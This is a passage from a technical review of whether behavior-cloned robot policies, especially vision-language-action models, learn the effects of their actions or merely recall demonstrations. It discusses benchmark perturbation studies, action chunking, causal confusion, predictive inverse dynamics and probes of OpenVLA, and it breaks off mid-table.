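Pan and colleagues call the advantage of flow and two-round policies "manifold adherence". To measure it, they moved the simulated robot slightly off the recorded paths and collected the expert actions from the nearest recorded states as the columns of a matrix $A$. The error of a policy's action $a$ is its distance from the nearest linear combination of those actions,

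$$\min_c \lVert a - Ac\rVert.$$

Flow and the two-round policy had lower errors on this measure than regression, even though all the methods predicted held-out expert actions about equally well. In Pan and colleagues' example with the T-shaped block, a flow policy's planned paths ran straight into the block when it used few rounds but went around the side when it used more.

The policy may have gone around the block without foreseeing the collision, because the demonstrators went around it too. Manifold adherence also cannot distinguish recall from more general skill, since a policy that returned a neighbor's recorded action would have zero error. The averaging table that failed at least 88% of the time on Tool-Hang would also have zero error if it used the same neighbors. Pan and colleagues say they do not know why flow policies adhere better than regression policies, and they only conjecture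 that adherence is linked to success.

Pan and colleagues' results also weaken one of He and colleagues' arguments. When He and colleagues stopped training at the lowest held-out error, the policy could not yet reproduce even its training actions accurately. They concluded that good performance requires overfitting. But Pan and colleagues found that held-out error predicts performance poorly. One flow policy succeeded 6% of the time with a single round and 68% with nine, while its held-out error fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Training past the lowest held-out error may therefore improve a policy for reasons other than memorization.

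### Changing the scene or the instruction

Most tests of memorization in VLAs use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Many VLAs succeed on more than 90% of episodes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard evaluation repeats the training tasks with shifts in object position too small to notice, so a policy could score highly by replaying what it learned.

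Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered the tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. The table gives success rates for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open-source model OpenVLA:

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Does the right action change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8% | 59.7% | no |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | yes |
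| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | no |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | no |
| Background textures | 78.5% | 92.4% | no |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | no |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | yes, if the target moves |

Both policies performed fairly well with new lighting and backgrounds but badly with a new viewpoint or starting pose. Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into added objects and moved targets. Adding objects reduced the performance of several models, including π0, only a little, but moving the targets reduced it much more.

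OpenVLA-OFT tolerated reworded instructions, apparently because it made little use of them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they kept the scene the same but changed the target object in the instruction, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and policies tended to carry out the original task.

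The cloning loss allows a policy to recall stored actions. If a scene appears in training with only one task, the image is enough to predict the demonstrator's actions, and using the instruction does not lower the loss. Richens and colleagues' theorem about goal-directed agents barely applies to such a policy, because its actions hardly vary with the goal.

Zhou and colleagues told a VLA to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket after replacing the bottle with a can of soup, and the VLA reached for the can. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the gripper closed on empty air. With the bottle present, the VLA picked it up even when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. When they moved the target by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond about 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

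These failures fit the lookup view, since the training scene most similar to a counter without the bottle is presumably the same counter with it. But the policies still depend on their cameras. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, performance fell to nearly zero, whereas a policy that replayed a whole recorded movement from memory would have lost much less. When they blacked out only the third-person camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes.

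Training on more varied data helped with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with new camera viewpoints, but it rose only from 22% to 30% with new starting poses.

### Problems with LIBERO-PRO, and a higher score

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) describes several problems with using LIBERO-PRO to compare models. The headline score averages over all types of change, including new object colors and reworded instructions, which leave the layout and task unchanged. OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall despite solving none of the tests that move objects or change the task. The benchmark's public release lacks the files for background changes, and some starting scenes contain objects that collide with each other.

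The tests that change the task have a more serious problem, because a policy's score depends on which instruction the evaluators give it. π0.5 averages 0.01 on the public leaderboard, but 0.26 in an independent evaluation that used the instructions in the altered task files. A policy given the original instruction would fail a check for the new goal even if it followed that instruction correctly. The near-zero scores on these tests are therefore weaker evidence of memorization than they first seemed. Fei and colleagues' target-replacement test avoids this problem because they changed the instruction along with the goal.

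Singh and Kanjilal also report a much better result for their own policy, RageVLA, which has a flow-matching action head. It scores 0.72 overall, against 0.53 for π0.5, the best earlier VLA, and a larger version scores 0.73. RageVLA averages 0.52 on the tests with changed tasks. They ran the evaluation themselves, with one training run per model, so the figures need independent confirmation.

Much of RageVLA's performance comes from its training data. Singh and Kanjilal cut LIBERO's demonstrations into phases such as approaching, grasping and placing, and recorded the gripper's path in each phase relative to the object it was acting on. They then moved and rotated the objects at random and applied the same changes to the recorded paths. They ran each new trajectory in a simulator and kept the more than 130,000 that completed the task. The policy receives a list of the objects in view and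 their positions, which a separate network computes from the camera images.

When Singh and Kanjilal moved a target by 28 centimeters, RageVLA still succeeded in 86.5% of episodes. When they shuffled the listed object positions but left the images correct, the policy's success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The policy acts on where objects are rather than simply returning to where those objects stood in LIBERO's original scenes.

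The policy could still be recalling stored movements. A program could store gripper paths relative to a bottle, look up where the bottle is now, and shift a stored path to that place. This would work almost anywhere on the table without the program having to predict what the gripper will do to the bottle. Singh and Kanjilal did use the simulator to check the consequences of each path, but they did so while preparing the data, and the policy learned only from the paths that passed.

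### Tests that leave the effects of actions unchanged

None of these benchmarks deliberately changes the transition function. Changing the lighting, textures, image noise or camera viewpoint affects only the policy's image input, and rewording the instruction affects only its text input. Changing the target's position, the robot's starting pose or the goal changes which action is right. The simulator still applies the same physics, so the same command in the same physical state has the same result.

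When a bottle is moved, closing the gripper at the old location no longer picks anything up. To pick up the bottle, the policy only has to locate it, without learning anything new about what closing a gripper does.

Zhou and colleagues varied object size along with color and texture. Size can change the physical result of an action, since a wider bottle might jam in a gripper that a narrower one would fit. But their object tests mix size with the changes in appearance, so we can learn little from the scores about whether a policy can anticipate a different physical result.

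A more direct test would make an object heavier or a table more slippery without changing the images, and then examine what the policy did after its first movement. If a cup slid too far, the policy might push more gently next time. But a feedback controller also makes a smaller correction when less distance remains, so the experimenter would have to return the cup to its starting position before comparing the second push with the first.

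### Generalizing without predicting

If such experiments eventually showed that no capable robot policy works by lookup, that would establish that policies generalize from scenes to actions, but not that they have forward models. The proportional controller from the cup example works from starting positions that nobody recorded, so it is not a lookup table, but it also makes no predictions.

Training a policy to predict does not guarantee that it will cope with new scenes. Fei and colleagues tested WorldVLA, whose training includes world modeling, and its success rate fell from 79.1% to 0.3% when they moved the camera. The comparison is confounded because WorldVLA has no wrist camera, and other models without one also did badly. Still, the result suggests that a policy's robustness is a poor guide to whether its training included prediction.

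The gripper closing on empty air is better evidence about forward models, because a policy that used accurate predictions should have detected that the grasp would fail. It is still inconclusive, because no demonstrator faced a counter without the bottle, so cloning never trained the network to do anything else there. The network could predict that the gripper will close on nothing but not use that prediction to choose an action, and so still output the usual grasp.

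A policy that works by lookup could also encode some information about outcomes. A network that recalls a chunk of actions might represent how the movement usually ends, for instance with the cup in the gripper, which would be an on-policy prediction. The similarity measure used for lookup might also carry information about consequences. If demonstrators always handled full cups differently from empty ones, a good measure would have to separate the two, even where they look almost the same.

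A plain table of good actions can also reflect knowledge of consequences. A demonstrator who knows that full cups spill will lift them slowly, and a table made from recordings of those lifts will pair full cups with slow lifts. A robot that follows the table will spill less than one that lifts every cup at the same speed. But the demonstrator predicted the spill, and the table contains only the resulting action. It has no entry for lifting a full cup quickly. An analyst could guess from the slow lifts that a quick one would spill the water, but the demonstrator might equally have lifted slowly because of tiredness or worry about straining an arm.

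## What demonstrations can teach about the effects of actions

The cloning loss scores only predicted actions, but training could also reward a network for predicting what happens next if doing so helps it match the demonstrator's commands. The best argument that it helps comes from action chunks.

### The tenth command in a chunk

Suppose a policy outputs ten commands at once. The demonstrator chose the tenth command after seeing the tenth camera image, but the policy has only the history up to the first image, $h_t$. If the demonstrator acted on the current observation alone, the correct distribution for the tenth command is

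$$p(a_{t+9} \mid h_t) = \int p(a_{t+9} \mid o_{t+9})\; p(o_{t+9} \mid h_t)\, \mathrm{d}o_{t+9}.$$

To get the tenth command in a chunk right, the policy must in effect average the demonstrator's responses to the scenes that could have arisen by then, weighting each response by the probability of its scene. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) similarly defines a chunked policy as the commands that result from simulating a one-step policy on a model of the environment.

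A chunk can carry information about the environment that a single command does not. Under the earlier rule of pushing by half the remaining distance, if the cup starts 8 centimeters from the coaster, the first three commands for the ordinary cup, which moves as far as the push, are 4, 2 and 1 centimeters. For the slippery cup, which moves three times as far, they are 4, −2 and 1. The first command is the same for both cups but the second differs, so a policy must distinguish between the cups to output the right chunk for each.

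Errors in that information also cause larger mistakes. A policy that carried out the chunk 4, 2, 1 on the slippery cup without feedback would leave it 13 centimeters past the coaster, whereas the same rule with feedback after every push would bring it within 1 centimeter. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) attributes an "implicit dynamics model" to chunked policies and warns that they lose the ability to react to recent changes when this model is inaccurate.

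However, the second factor in the integral is only an on-policy prediction, and the integral has no term for a 10-centimeter push that the demonstrator would not make. The network also doesn't have to compute the integral. For the ordinary cup, it could learn to output a half, a quarter and an eighth of the observed distance without representing where the cup will be in between. And the assumption about the demonstrator may be false. A demonstrator who decided at the start to go around the kettle on the left is following a plan, and the policy could predict the tenth command by recognizing that plan.

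A simpler interpretation is that the chunk is a memorized path. In many systems a command is a target position for the hand or the joints, so ten commands trace out where the hand should go. The tenth command then predicts only the position of the robot's own hand, which the network can learn from similar recordings without predicting what the cup will do.

The success of chunking does not show which of these readings is correct. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) argues that chunking helps mainly because the policy acts on an earlier observation, when the robot has had less time to drift from the situations in the recordings. Its experiments show that policies can predict a demonstrator's later actions well from a delayed observation. A policy could do this either by predicting how the scene will change or by reproducing a memorized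 path.

The 2025 analysis of chunking assumes that small errors die out when the robot acts without feedback. Goyal (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* by adding a small error to an action and measuring whether it grew or shrank. Neither finishing the chunk nor replanning consistently shrank the error. Goyal also trained networks to successfully predict, from camera images and joint readings, whether an error would grow during the rest of the chunk. The robot's inputs therefore contain information about this kind of consequence. But the networks learned to use that information by training on deliberately disturbed actions, which ordinary demonstrations do not provide.

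### Why predicting the future leaves the ideal policy unchanged

Engineers can also train a policy to predict the future explicitly. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, asks whether this gives it abilities that a cloned policy lacks. The world-action models that Yu considers predict a future $y$ from the history $h$, and then predict the action that goes with that future. With unlimited demonstrations, perfect training and the same inputs, they have the same ideal action distribution as a cloned policy:

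$$\int p(y \mid h)\; p(a \mid h, y)\, \mathrm{d}y = p(a \mid h).$$

The right-hand side is how often the demonstrators took each action in that situation. If they pushed a cup gently 90% of the time and hard 10% of the time, both models will too, regardless of how each push affects the cup. The identity also holds when $a$ is a chunk of actions and $y$ is a sequence of images. It requires the world-action model to sample futures as often as they occurred in the recordings. A model that always picks the most likely future, or that uses a separate check to reject bad ones, can behave differently.

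Yu also works out how badly an on-policy predictor must do as a forward model. Suppose an analyst asks about candidate actions, choosing each action $a$ with probability $\rho(a)$. A predictor that ignores the action can do no better than output the average of the outcome distributions, $T_\rho$. Its average error is then

$$\sum_a \rho(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T_a \,\|\, T_\rho),$$

where $T_a$ is the true distribution of outcomes after action $a$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. If gentle pushes never topple the cup, hard pushes always do, and the analyst asks about both equally often, the best such predictor always answers "50%". Its error is one bit per question, and no amount of further training can reduce it.

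A complete world-action model contains more than its prediction of the future. By Bayes' rule, its two parts together give the probability of each outcome after each action that the demonstrators took:

$$p(y \mid h, a) = \frac{p(y \mid h)\; p(a \mid h, y)}{p(a \mid h)}.$$

This probability differs between the two cases described earlier, for which an on-policy predictor makes the same prediction. In this example, the cases are two kitchens where demonstrators push hard 10% of the time.

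| Quantity | Only hard pushes topple the cup | Any push may topple it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the cloned policy pushes hard | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| On-policy prediction of a fall | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the push was hard, if the cup fell | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a fall after a hard push | 1 | 0.1 |

The ideal cloned policy is identical in the two kitchens, so an analyst could not use its choice of push to learn how the kitchens differ. The ideal world-action model contains information about the difference, but it averages over futures when it acts, so it still pushes hard 10% of the time. To benefit from that information, someone would have to specify each candidate push, compute its likely outcome and choose the push with the better outcome.

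A cloned policy with long enough chunks could carry some of this information too. In the kitchen where only hard pushes topple the cup, the demonstrators would set the cup upright after some hard pushes but never after gentle ones. In the other kitchen, they would do so after a tenth of the hard pushes and a tenth of the gentle ones. A flow-matching head learns a distribution over whole chunks, so its ideal output would differ between the kitchens. An analyst could use that output to infer the effects of both kinds of push, but this would work only for pushes that the demonstrators made and outcomes that they reacted to before the chunk ended.

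### When recorded outcomes reveal the effects of actions

The bottom row of the table describes what happened after demonstrators pushed hard. Yu lists three conditions under which this matches what would happen if the robot chose to push hard. Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one the same action would produce for the robot. This condition could fail if the label "hard push" covered two different movements. Exchangeability means that, among recordings with the same history, the demonstrator's choice of push is unrelated to how the cup would respond to each push. Positivity means that demonstrators sometimes took the action in that situation.

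Positivity fails if the demonstrator only pushes the cup from the left. Suppose the cloth on the table has a nap that lets cups slide to the right but catches them when they move to the left. The recordings could look exactly like ones made on a cloth without a nap, however many there were. A network might assume that pushes from the right mirror pushes from the left, and it would usually be correct, but that assumption would come from its architecture or pretraining rather than from the recordings.

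Yu uses a case like this to show how much missing information can cost. There are two actions, and the demonstrators always take the first, which earns 1/2. The second action earns 1 in one environment and 0 in another. A learner that has only the recordings cannot tell the environments apart, so it must choose the second action with the same probability $p$ in both. Its regret is

$$\frac{1-p}{2} \quad \text{if the second action is better, and} \quad \frac{p}{2} \quad \text{if it is worse.}$$

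The larger of these regrets is at least 1/4, which the learner can achieve by tossing a coin to choose its action. The ideal cloned policy always takes the first action, so its worst-case regret is 1/2. A learner that tries the second action once finds out which environment it is in and can then have zero regret.

Yu's two environments are symmetrical, but kitchens usually aren't, because people tend to avoid actions they expect to go badly. Copying people is therefore often safer than the worst case suggests. The result also applies only to learners that get all their information from the recordings, but a VLA may have learned about cloth from pretraining.

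More varied demonstrations do not solve the problem if exchangeability fails. Suppose half the cups are full, and the demonstrator can feel which ones, but the cameras don't show it. The demonstrator lifts full cups slowly and empty cups quickly, so the recordings contain many quick lifts and no spills. But a robot that lifted every cup quickly would spill half of them. A cloned policy would lift quickly half the time, as the demonstrator does, but regardless of which cups were full, so it would spill a quarter of them.

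### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Hidden information of this kind misleads a learner about the results of actions, whereas causal confusion is a mistake about why the demonstrator acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for more than an instant, so the light is a good predictor of braking in the next frame. A cloned policy can achieve a low loss by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, it will fail to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until the car brakes.

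A forward model of braking would include the fact that braking turns on the light, which the policy has not learned. But the cloning loss does not penalize this mistake while the demonstrator is driving, because the light and the braking then occur together.

De Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. These policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without the previous action or never performed as well. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the policy's held-out error and its score. De Haan and colleagues also cite a simulated driving experiment in which a policy given the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than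 one without it, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

A robot policy may need history to detect things that a single image does not show, such as a slight tilt or a film of oil. But that history also reveals the robot's recent actions, and the policy may simply continue them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this as a common special case of causal confusion. Its method assumes that the previous action is the misleading input, so it can correct the problem from recordings alone.

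Other remedies require more information than the recordings contain. De Haan and colleagues train a network to act on many subsets of its inputs, then find the best subset by asking the expert about selected scenes or by running the policy and measuring its reward. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, decide which inputs to hide by using the experimenter's control over the starting state. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked.

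### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a separate problem they call delusion. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it, and a model learns to predict recordings of the expert. The model cannot see where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. Because a prize followed every choice in the recordings, the model then treats its own guess as an informed expert's choice. It predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

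The error can persist even when the model sees the results of its actions. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, a model imitates a gambler who faces five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The gambler knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and gets nothing. If it treats its own choice as the gambler's, the evidence for machine 3 over any other machine is

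$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.1 \times 0.75} = 2.$$

So a losing play doubles the odds that the machine is the best one. If the model updates only on the result, the ratio is 0.25/0.75, and the odds fall to a third of their previous value. In Ortega and colleagues' sample runs of 20 rounds, two of the three models that treated their own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine, while all three that updated only on results came to favor the best one.

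A robot could make the same mistake with the cups. If it happened to lift a full cup quickly, it might treat the quick lift as a sign that the cup was empty and continue as demonstrators did with empty cups. This could happen within a single chunk, since later commands in the recordings are consistent with earlier ones. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when observations reveal what the expert knew, as they would if the cups were transparent.

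The remedy requires an expert during training. The model chooses its own actions, and at each step the expert indicates what they would have done. Fixed recordings cannot replace the expert, because once the model departs from a recording, the rest of that recording no longer shows what would have followed. Another recording might contain the model's action, but the expert in it may have taken that action because the prize was somewhere else.

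### Slips, corrections and experiments

Real demonstrations are less tidy than these examples, which somewhat strengthens the case that cloning can teach a policy the effects of its actions. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes recordings in which players steering a character through a maze paused, made detours and corrected small mistakes. A slip can work like a small experiment. If someone's hand jerks and pushes a cup too far, the force of the push does not depend on what the person knew about the cup, so the result reveals the effect of such a push. Researchers can get the same benefit by adding random noise to the commands during a demonstration. Slips and added noise both cover only actions close to the ones that demonstrators intended.

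Large robot datasets contain more variety. Different robots and operators may push the same kind of cup from different sides, although this helps only if the situations are otherwise comparable. Some datasets, including π0.7's training data, also contain recordings of earlier policies. A policy's action depends only on its inputs and random noise, so it cannot reflect hidden knowledge like that of the person lifting cups. If the new policy receives the same inputs as the earlier one, the recorded outcomes should reveal the effects of the actions.

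Demonstrations can contain a lot of information about what actions do, but cloning uses little of it directly. If a demonstrator accidentally pushes a cup too far and then corrects the mistake, a one-step policy learns how to act once the cup is there, but it never has to predict which pushes would send it there.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers a stronger reply by showing that a cloned policy can learn how to discover the effects of actions for itself. The simplest environment in the paper has five variables, A to E, with new random causal links between them in every episode. An expert first sets each variable in turn and observes what happens to the others. The expert then receives a cue indicating which variable to maximize, works out the best intervention and makes it.

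Lampinen and colleagues cloned this expert from recordings in which D never affected E, even indirectly. They then tested the agent in episodes where D had the strongest influence on E. The agent carried out the experiments, used the results, and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as choosing the intervention that had changed E most. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on just those five even when the combination was new.

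Lampinen and colleagues' findings do not contradict those of Ortega and colleagues. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the expert starts each episode without knowing the causal links, so its early choices reflect no knowledge that the agent lacks. The agent also has to act for itself during the test, and observing the variables alone was not enough.

The agent's behavior shows that it uses information about what specific interventions do. But it gathers this information anew in each episode, using a procedure it learned from the demonstrations. A robot doing the same would nudge an unfamiliar cup, see how far it slides, and then choose how hard to push it. A robot could learn this by cloning only if its demonstrators did it too, and people rarely need to test cups they already know. Lampinen and colleagues also had enough data that the agent never saw the same episode twice, and they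 acknowledge that their environments are much simpler than the real world.

Language made some of the harder tasks easier. In one game, the agents had to discover whether shape, color or texture determined which object earned a reward. They learned and generalized more readily if they also learned to predict verbal explanations of the results. A language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text, solved a written version of the game when the relevant feature differed from the ones in its four worked examples, but only if those examples included explanations or reasoning. A VLA's backbone might bring similar abilities to a robot, but the experiments did not involve movement.

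### Why predicting a future state can save demonstrations

Yu's equivalence between cloned policies and world-action models assumes unlimited data. With few demonstrations, a policy that first predicts a future state can learn faster. Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) study such policies in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?* A state predictor forecasts where the demonstrator would be a few steps later, and an inverse model outputs an action that leads there.

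They prove that if the inverse model receives the true future state, its squared error is lower than that of the best cloned policy by

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_{s_{t+k} \mid s_t}\!\big(\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+k}]\big)\right].$$

$\Delta$ measures how much the expected action varies with the future state. In the earlier example, half the demonstrators push the cup left (−1) and half push it right (+1). A cloned policy's best single guess, 0, has a squared error of 1. If the inverse model also receives a future state with the cup on the left, it can output −1 with no error, so $\Delta = 1$. If everyone pushes the same way, $\Delta = 0$ and the future state adds nothing. When the policy runs, it must use a predicted future, and errors in the prediction reduce or reverse this advantage.

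In four simulated navigation tasks, cloning needed on average about three times as many demonstrations as the two-part policy to reach the same performance, and up to five times as many in some cases. In a 3D video game, the two-part policy reached 87% of the milestones with 15 demonstrations, while cloning reached 81% with 25. The inverse model attended to the future state mainly near goals, where the players' actions varied most, and behaved much like a cloned policy elsewhere.

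These gains did not require a forward model, because both state predictors were lookup tables that received no candidate action. For the navigation tasks, Schäfer and colleagues' predictor found the most similar recorded state and returned the one that followed it. In the video game, it returned the state that one recording had reached slightly later than the current time. The inverse model allowed the policy to adapt. Microsoft reports that replaying a player's recorded commands failed because network delays soon put them out of step with the game, whereas the two-part policy adjusted and stayed on course.

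Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* why inverse models need fewer examples than cloned policies. If an agent in a maze has moved one square to the right, its action was "right", and this rule holds everywhere in the maze and for every goal, whereas a cloned policy has to learn the route. An inverse model's task is also less random, because even when two equally good routes make the expert's next action uncertain, the resulting move still identifies the action.

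Morin and colleagues combined a few recordings that included actions with many that showed only states or images. On 9 of 16 video games, using an inverse model to fill in the missing actions worked far better than cloning the few complete recordings. The advantage tended to be larger in games where the character moved only in response to the player. It was also large in a simulated block-pushing task with a T-shaped block, where each action is a location for the pusher, so the next image nearly reveals the action.

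An easily learned inverse model may still contain only part of what a forward model would. In Morin and colleagues' maze, a simple linear rule gives the right action for every recorded move because the expert never walks into a wall. But the rule contains no information about what happens when an agent tries to walk through one.

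## What has been found inside trained policies

A network trained by behavior cloning may encode information about the effects of actions, even though the training does not require it. Researchers have begun to look for this information in the activations of trained robot policies.

### Probing OpenVLA for the change in the scene

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, trained probes on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA. OpenVLA is a behavior-cloned policy, though they describe it as a product of policy-based reinforcement learning, which they take to include behavior cloning as a special case. It generates actions token by token, as a language model generates text, and has no flow-matching head, so the results apply to models such as π0 only by analogy.

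The data were 400 episodes from LIBERO, 100 from each of its four main groups of tasks. At each step, Molinari and colleagues recorded the embedding of the camera image, which is the list of numbers that represents the image as it enters the main network. They also recorded the activations at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. They averaged both over the patches into which the model divides an image. The probes then had to predict how the embedding would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps:

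$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t.$$

They chose the change because the next scene looks so much like the present one that a probe could score well by copying it.

The scores below are $R^2$ values on held-out data for the best probe in each case. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average change scores 0.

| Steps ahead | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
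| 1 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

For comparison, Molinari and colleagues trained probes on the input embeddings alone. The best probe that used activations beat the best embedding probe in every group and at every distance. The middle layers gave the best predictions, and linear probes did at least as well as small neural networks. In an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, the embedding probes sometimes did better. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model and see hints that it emerged as training progressed.

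One of their results does not fit this conclusion well. The activations' advantage over the embeddings was smaller in versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO than in the original model. Fine-tuning should make the policy better at LIBERO tasks, so the advantage does not simply grow as the policy improves.

### What the probe scores can mean

The rise in $R^2$ with distance looks impressive, but much of it could occur without any foresight. Suppose one number in the embedding has the same variance at both times, with correlation $\rho$ between them. A linear probe that knows only its current value can predict the change with

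$$R^2 = \frac{1 - \rho}{2},$$

because unusual values tend to return toward the average. If the arm is unusually high now, it will probably be lower in 30 steps. With $\rho = 0.9$ the score is 0.05, and with $\rho = 0.2$ it is 0.4. Molinari and colleagues found that embeddings do become less similar as the gap between them widens. They attribute the rising scores to a better ratio of signal to noise over longer periods, which may also be part of the explanation.

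The evidence for a world model is therefore that probes on the activations scored higher than probes on the embeddings. Molinari and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, and all 123 probes with positive scores beat their shuffled versions. This rules out chance as the source of those scores, but it does not explain why the activations did better than the embeddings.

Their theoretical argument does not explain it either. They prove that, under a fixed policy, linear readouts can approach the best possible prediction of the future, given enough data and a rich enough set of features. The proof does not require the features to come from training on robots. It also treats the activations as a function of the current embedding, and under that assumption they can make information in the full embedding easier to read but cannot add any.

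A probe on a policy's activations might outperform one on its averaged input embeddings for at least two ordinary reasons. First, averaging the input embeddings over the patches blurs where things are in the image, but the network's layers can compute the gripper's position before the averaging, so the activation probe may just have a better description of the present. Second, the activations may encode the action that the policy is about to take. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that VLA activations often encode both object states and the robot's actions.

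A made-up example shows how much difference the second possibility could make. A cup and a coaster stand at random positions $s$ and $g$ along a line, drawn independently and with equal variance. The policy pushes the cup half the distance to the coaster, and the cup moves exactly as far as it is pushed. A probe trained only on the cup's position can predict the cup's movement with an $R^2$ of 0.5, because the movement also depends on where the coaster is. A probe trained on the policy's activations can decode the upcoming push and reaches an $R^2$ of 1, even though the policy has no information about how far cups move when pushed. The probe learned that from its own training data.

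Even without this problem, the result would concern on-policy prediction. The probe's target is the change that followed in the recorded episode, and Molinari and colleagues' theory likewise treats the robot and its surroundings as one system under a fixed policy. The study shows that information about the coming change can be decoded from OpenVLA, but it does not test whether the prediction would change if the robot took a different action, or whether the policy uses that information.

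An on-policy prediction is enough for some purposes. Molinari and colleagues propose a monitor that would translate the predicted change into readable features, such as a mug leaving the table, and let a person veto the action. They did not build the translator. The monitor would need only a prediction of what will happen if the policy goes ahead, so it would work equally well if the dynamics came from the probe rather than the policy. A person could not use it to find out which other action would be safer.

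### A test that would separate the explanations

Molinari and colleagues did not make the comparison that could decide between these readings. As a proposal, it might go as follows.

The baseline probe receives everything that could make prediction easy: the unaveraged input embeddings, the instruction and the action that the policy outputs. A second probe receives the same inputs plus the activations. If it does no better, the activations add nothing useful to those inputs, and there is no reason to conclude that the network is predicting the future scene. The test works best a few steps ahead, because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time and has not yet chosen most of the actions that will shape the scene 30 steps later. An untrained network of the same design would be a useful further control, because it also mixes the image patches before they are averaged.

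If the activations do help, the experimenter changes the action but keeps the scene the same. They find the part of an early layer that encodes the length of the coming push, overwrite it with another length, and read the predicted outcome from a later layer. However, the output of a probe that adds the scene and the action together will change after the edit even if the network doesn't predict the outcome.

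To avoid this, the outcome should be one that a simple probe cannot assemble for itself. The movement of the ordinary and slippery cups is such an outcome, provided that the policy can see which is which. A linear probe that finds slipperiness and push length as two separate numbers can only add weighted amounts of them:

| Cup | Push | True movement | Best the linear probe can do |
|---|---|---|---|
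| Ordinary | 5 cm | 5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Ordinary | 10 cm | 10 cm | 12.5 cm |
| Slippery | 5 cm | 15 cm | 17.5 cm |
| Slippery | 10 cm | 30 cm | 27.5 cm |

If a linear probe can recover the true movements from the trained network but not from the untrained one, the trained network has probably combined the two facts itself. If the probe's output also changes correctly when the experimenter overwrites the push, including with lengths the policy would never produce, the prediction is action-conditional.

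The robot's output is harder to interpret. The network builds the command from its internal representation of the push, so overwriting that representation will probably change the command whether or not the network predicts how the cup will move. It would be more informative if the policy carried out the inserted 10-centimeter push when the slippery cup had plenty of room, but shortened it when the cup would go over the edge. That would suggest that a predicted fall affected the command.

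It could also reflect habit, since people push more gently near edges. To rule this out, the recordings would have to contain 10-centimeter pushes equally rarely in both situations, and the experimenter would still want to edit the predicted fall directly without changing the represented push. Molinari and colleagues could not attempt such interventions because they had averaged over the image patches. They estimate that skipping the averaging would take much more computing power than they had.

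### Features that stay on

Mai and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of seven policies, including the flow-matching models π0 and π0.5. These networks re-express activations as a small number of active features drawn from a large dictionary. They sorted the features into three classes. Memorized features respond only in a few particular episodes, layouts or stretches of movement. Reactive features follow what is happening now, such as a grasp. Predictive features carry evidence about a later state or action.

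Four of the policies are world-action models. LingBot-VA imagines future images and then derives its actions from them, while Cosmos Policy generates both together. FastWAM and VLA-JEPA learn to predict the future in training but generate no future images when they run. For the features that represent the current image, the shares on LIBERO were:

| Policy | Trained to predict the future | Memorized | Reactive | Predictive |
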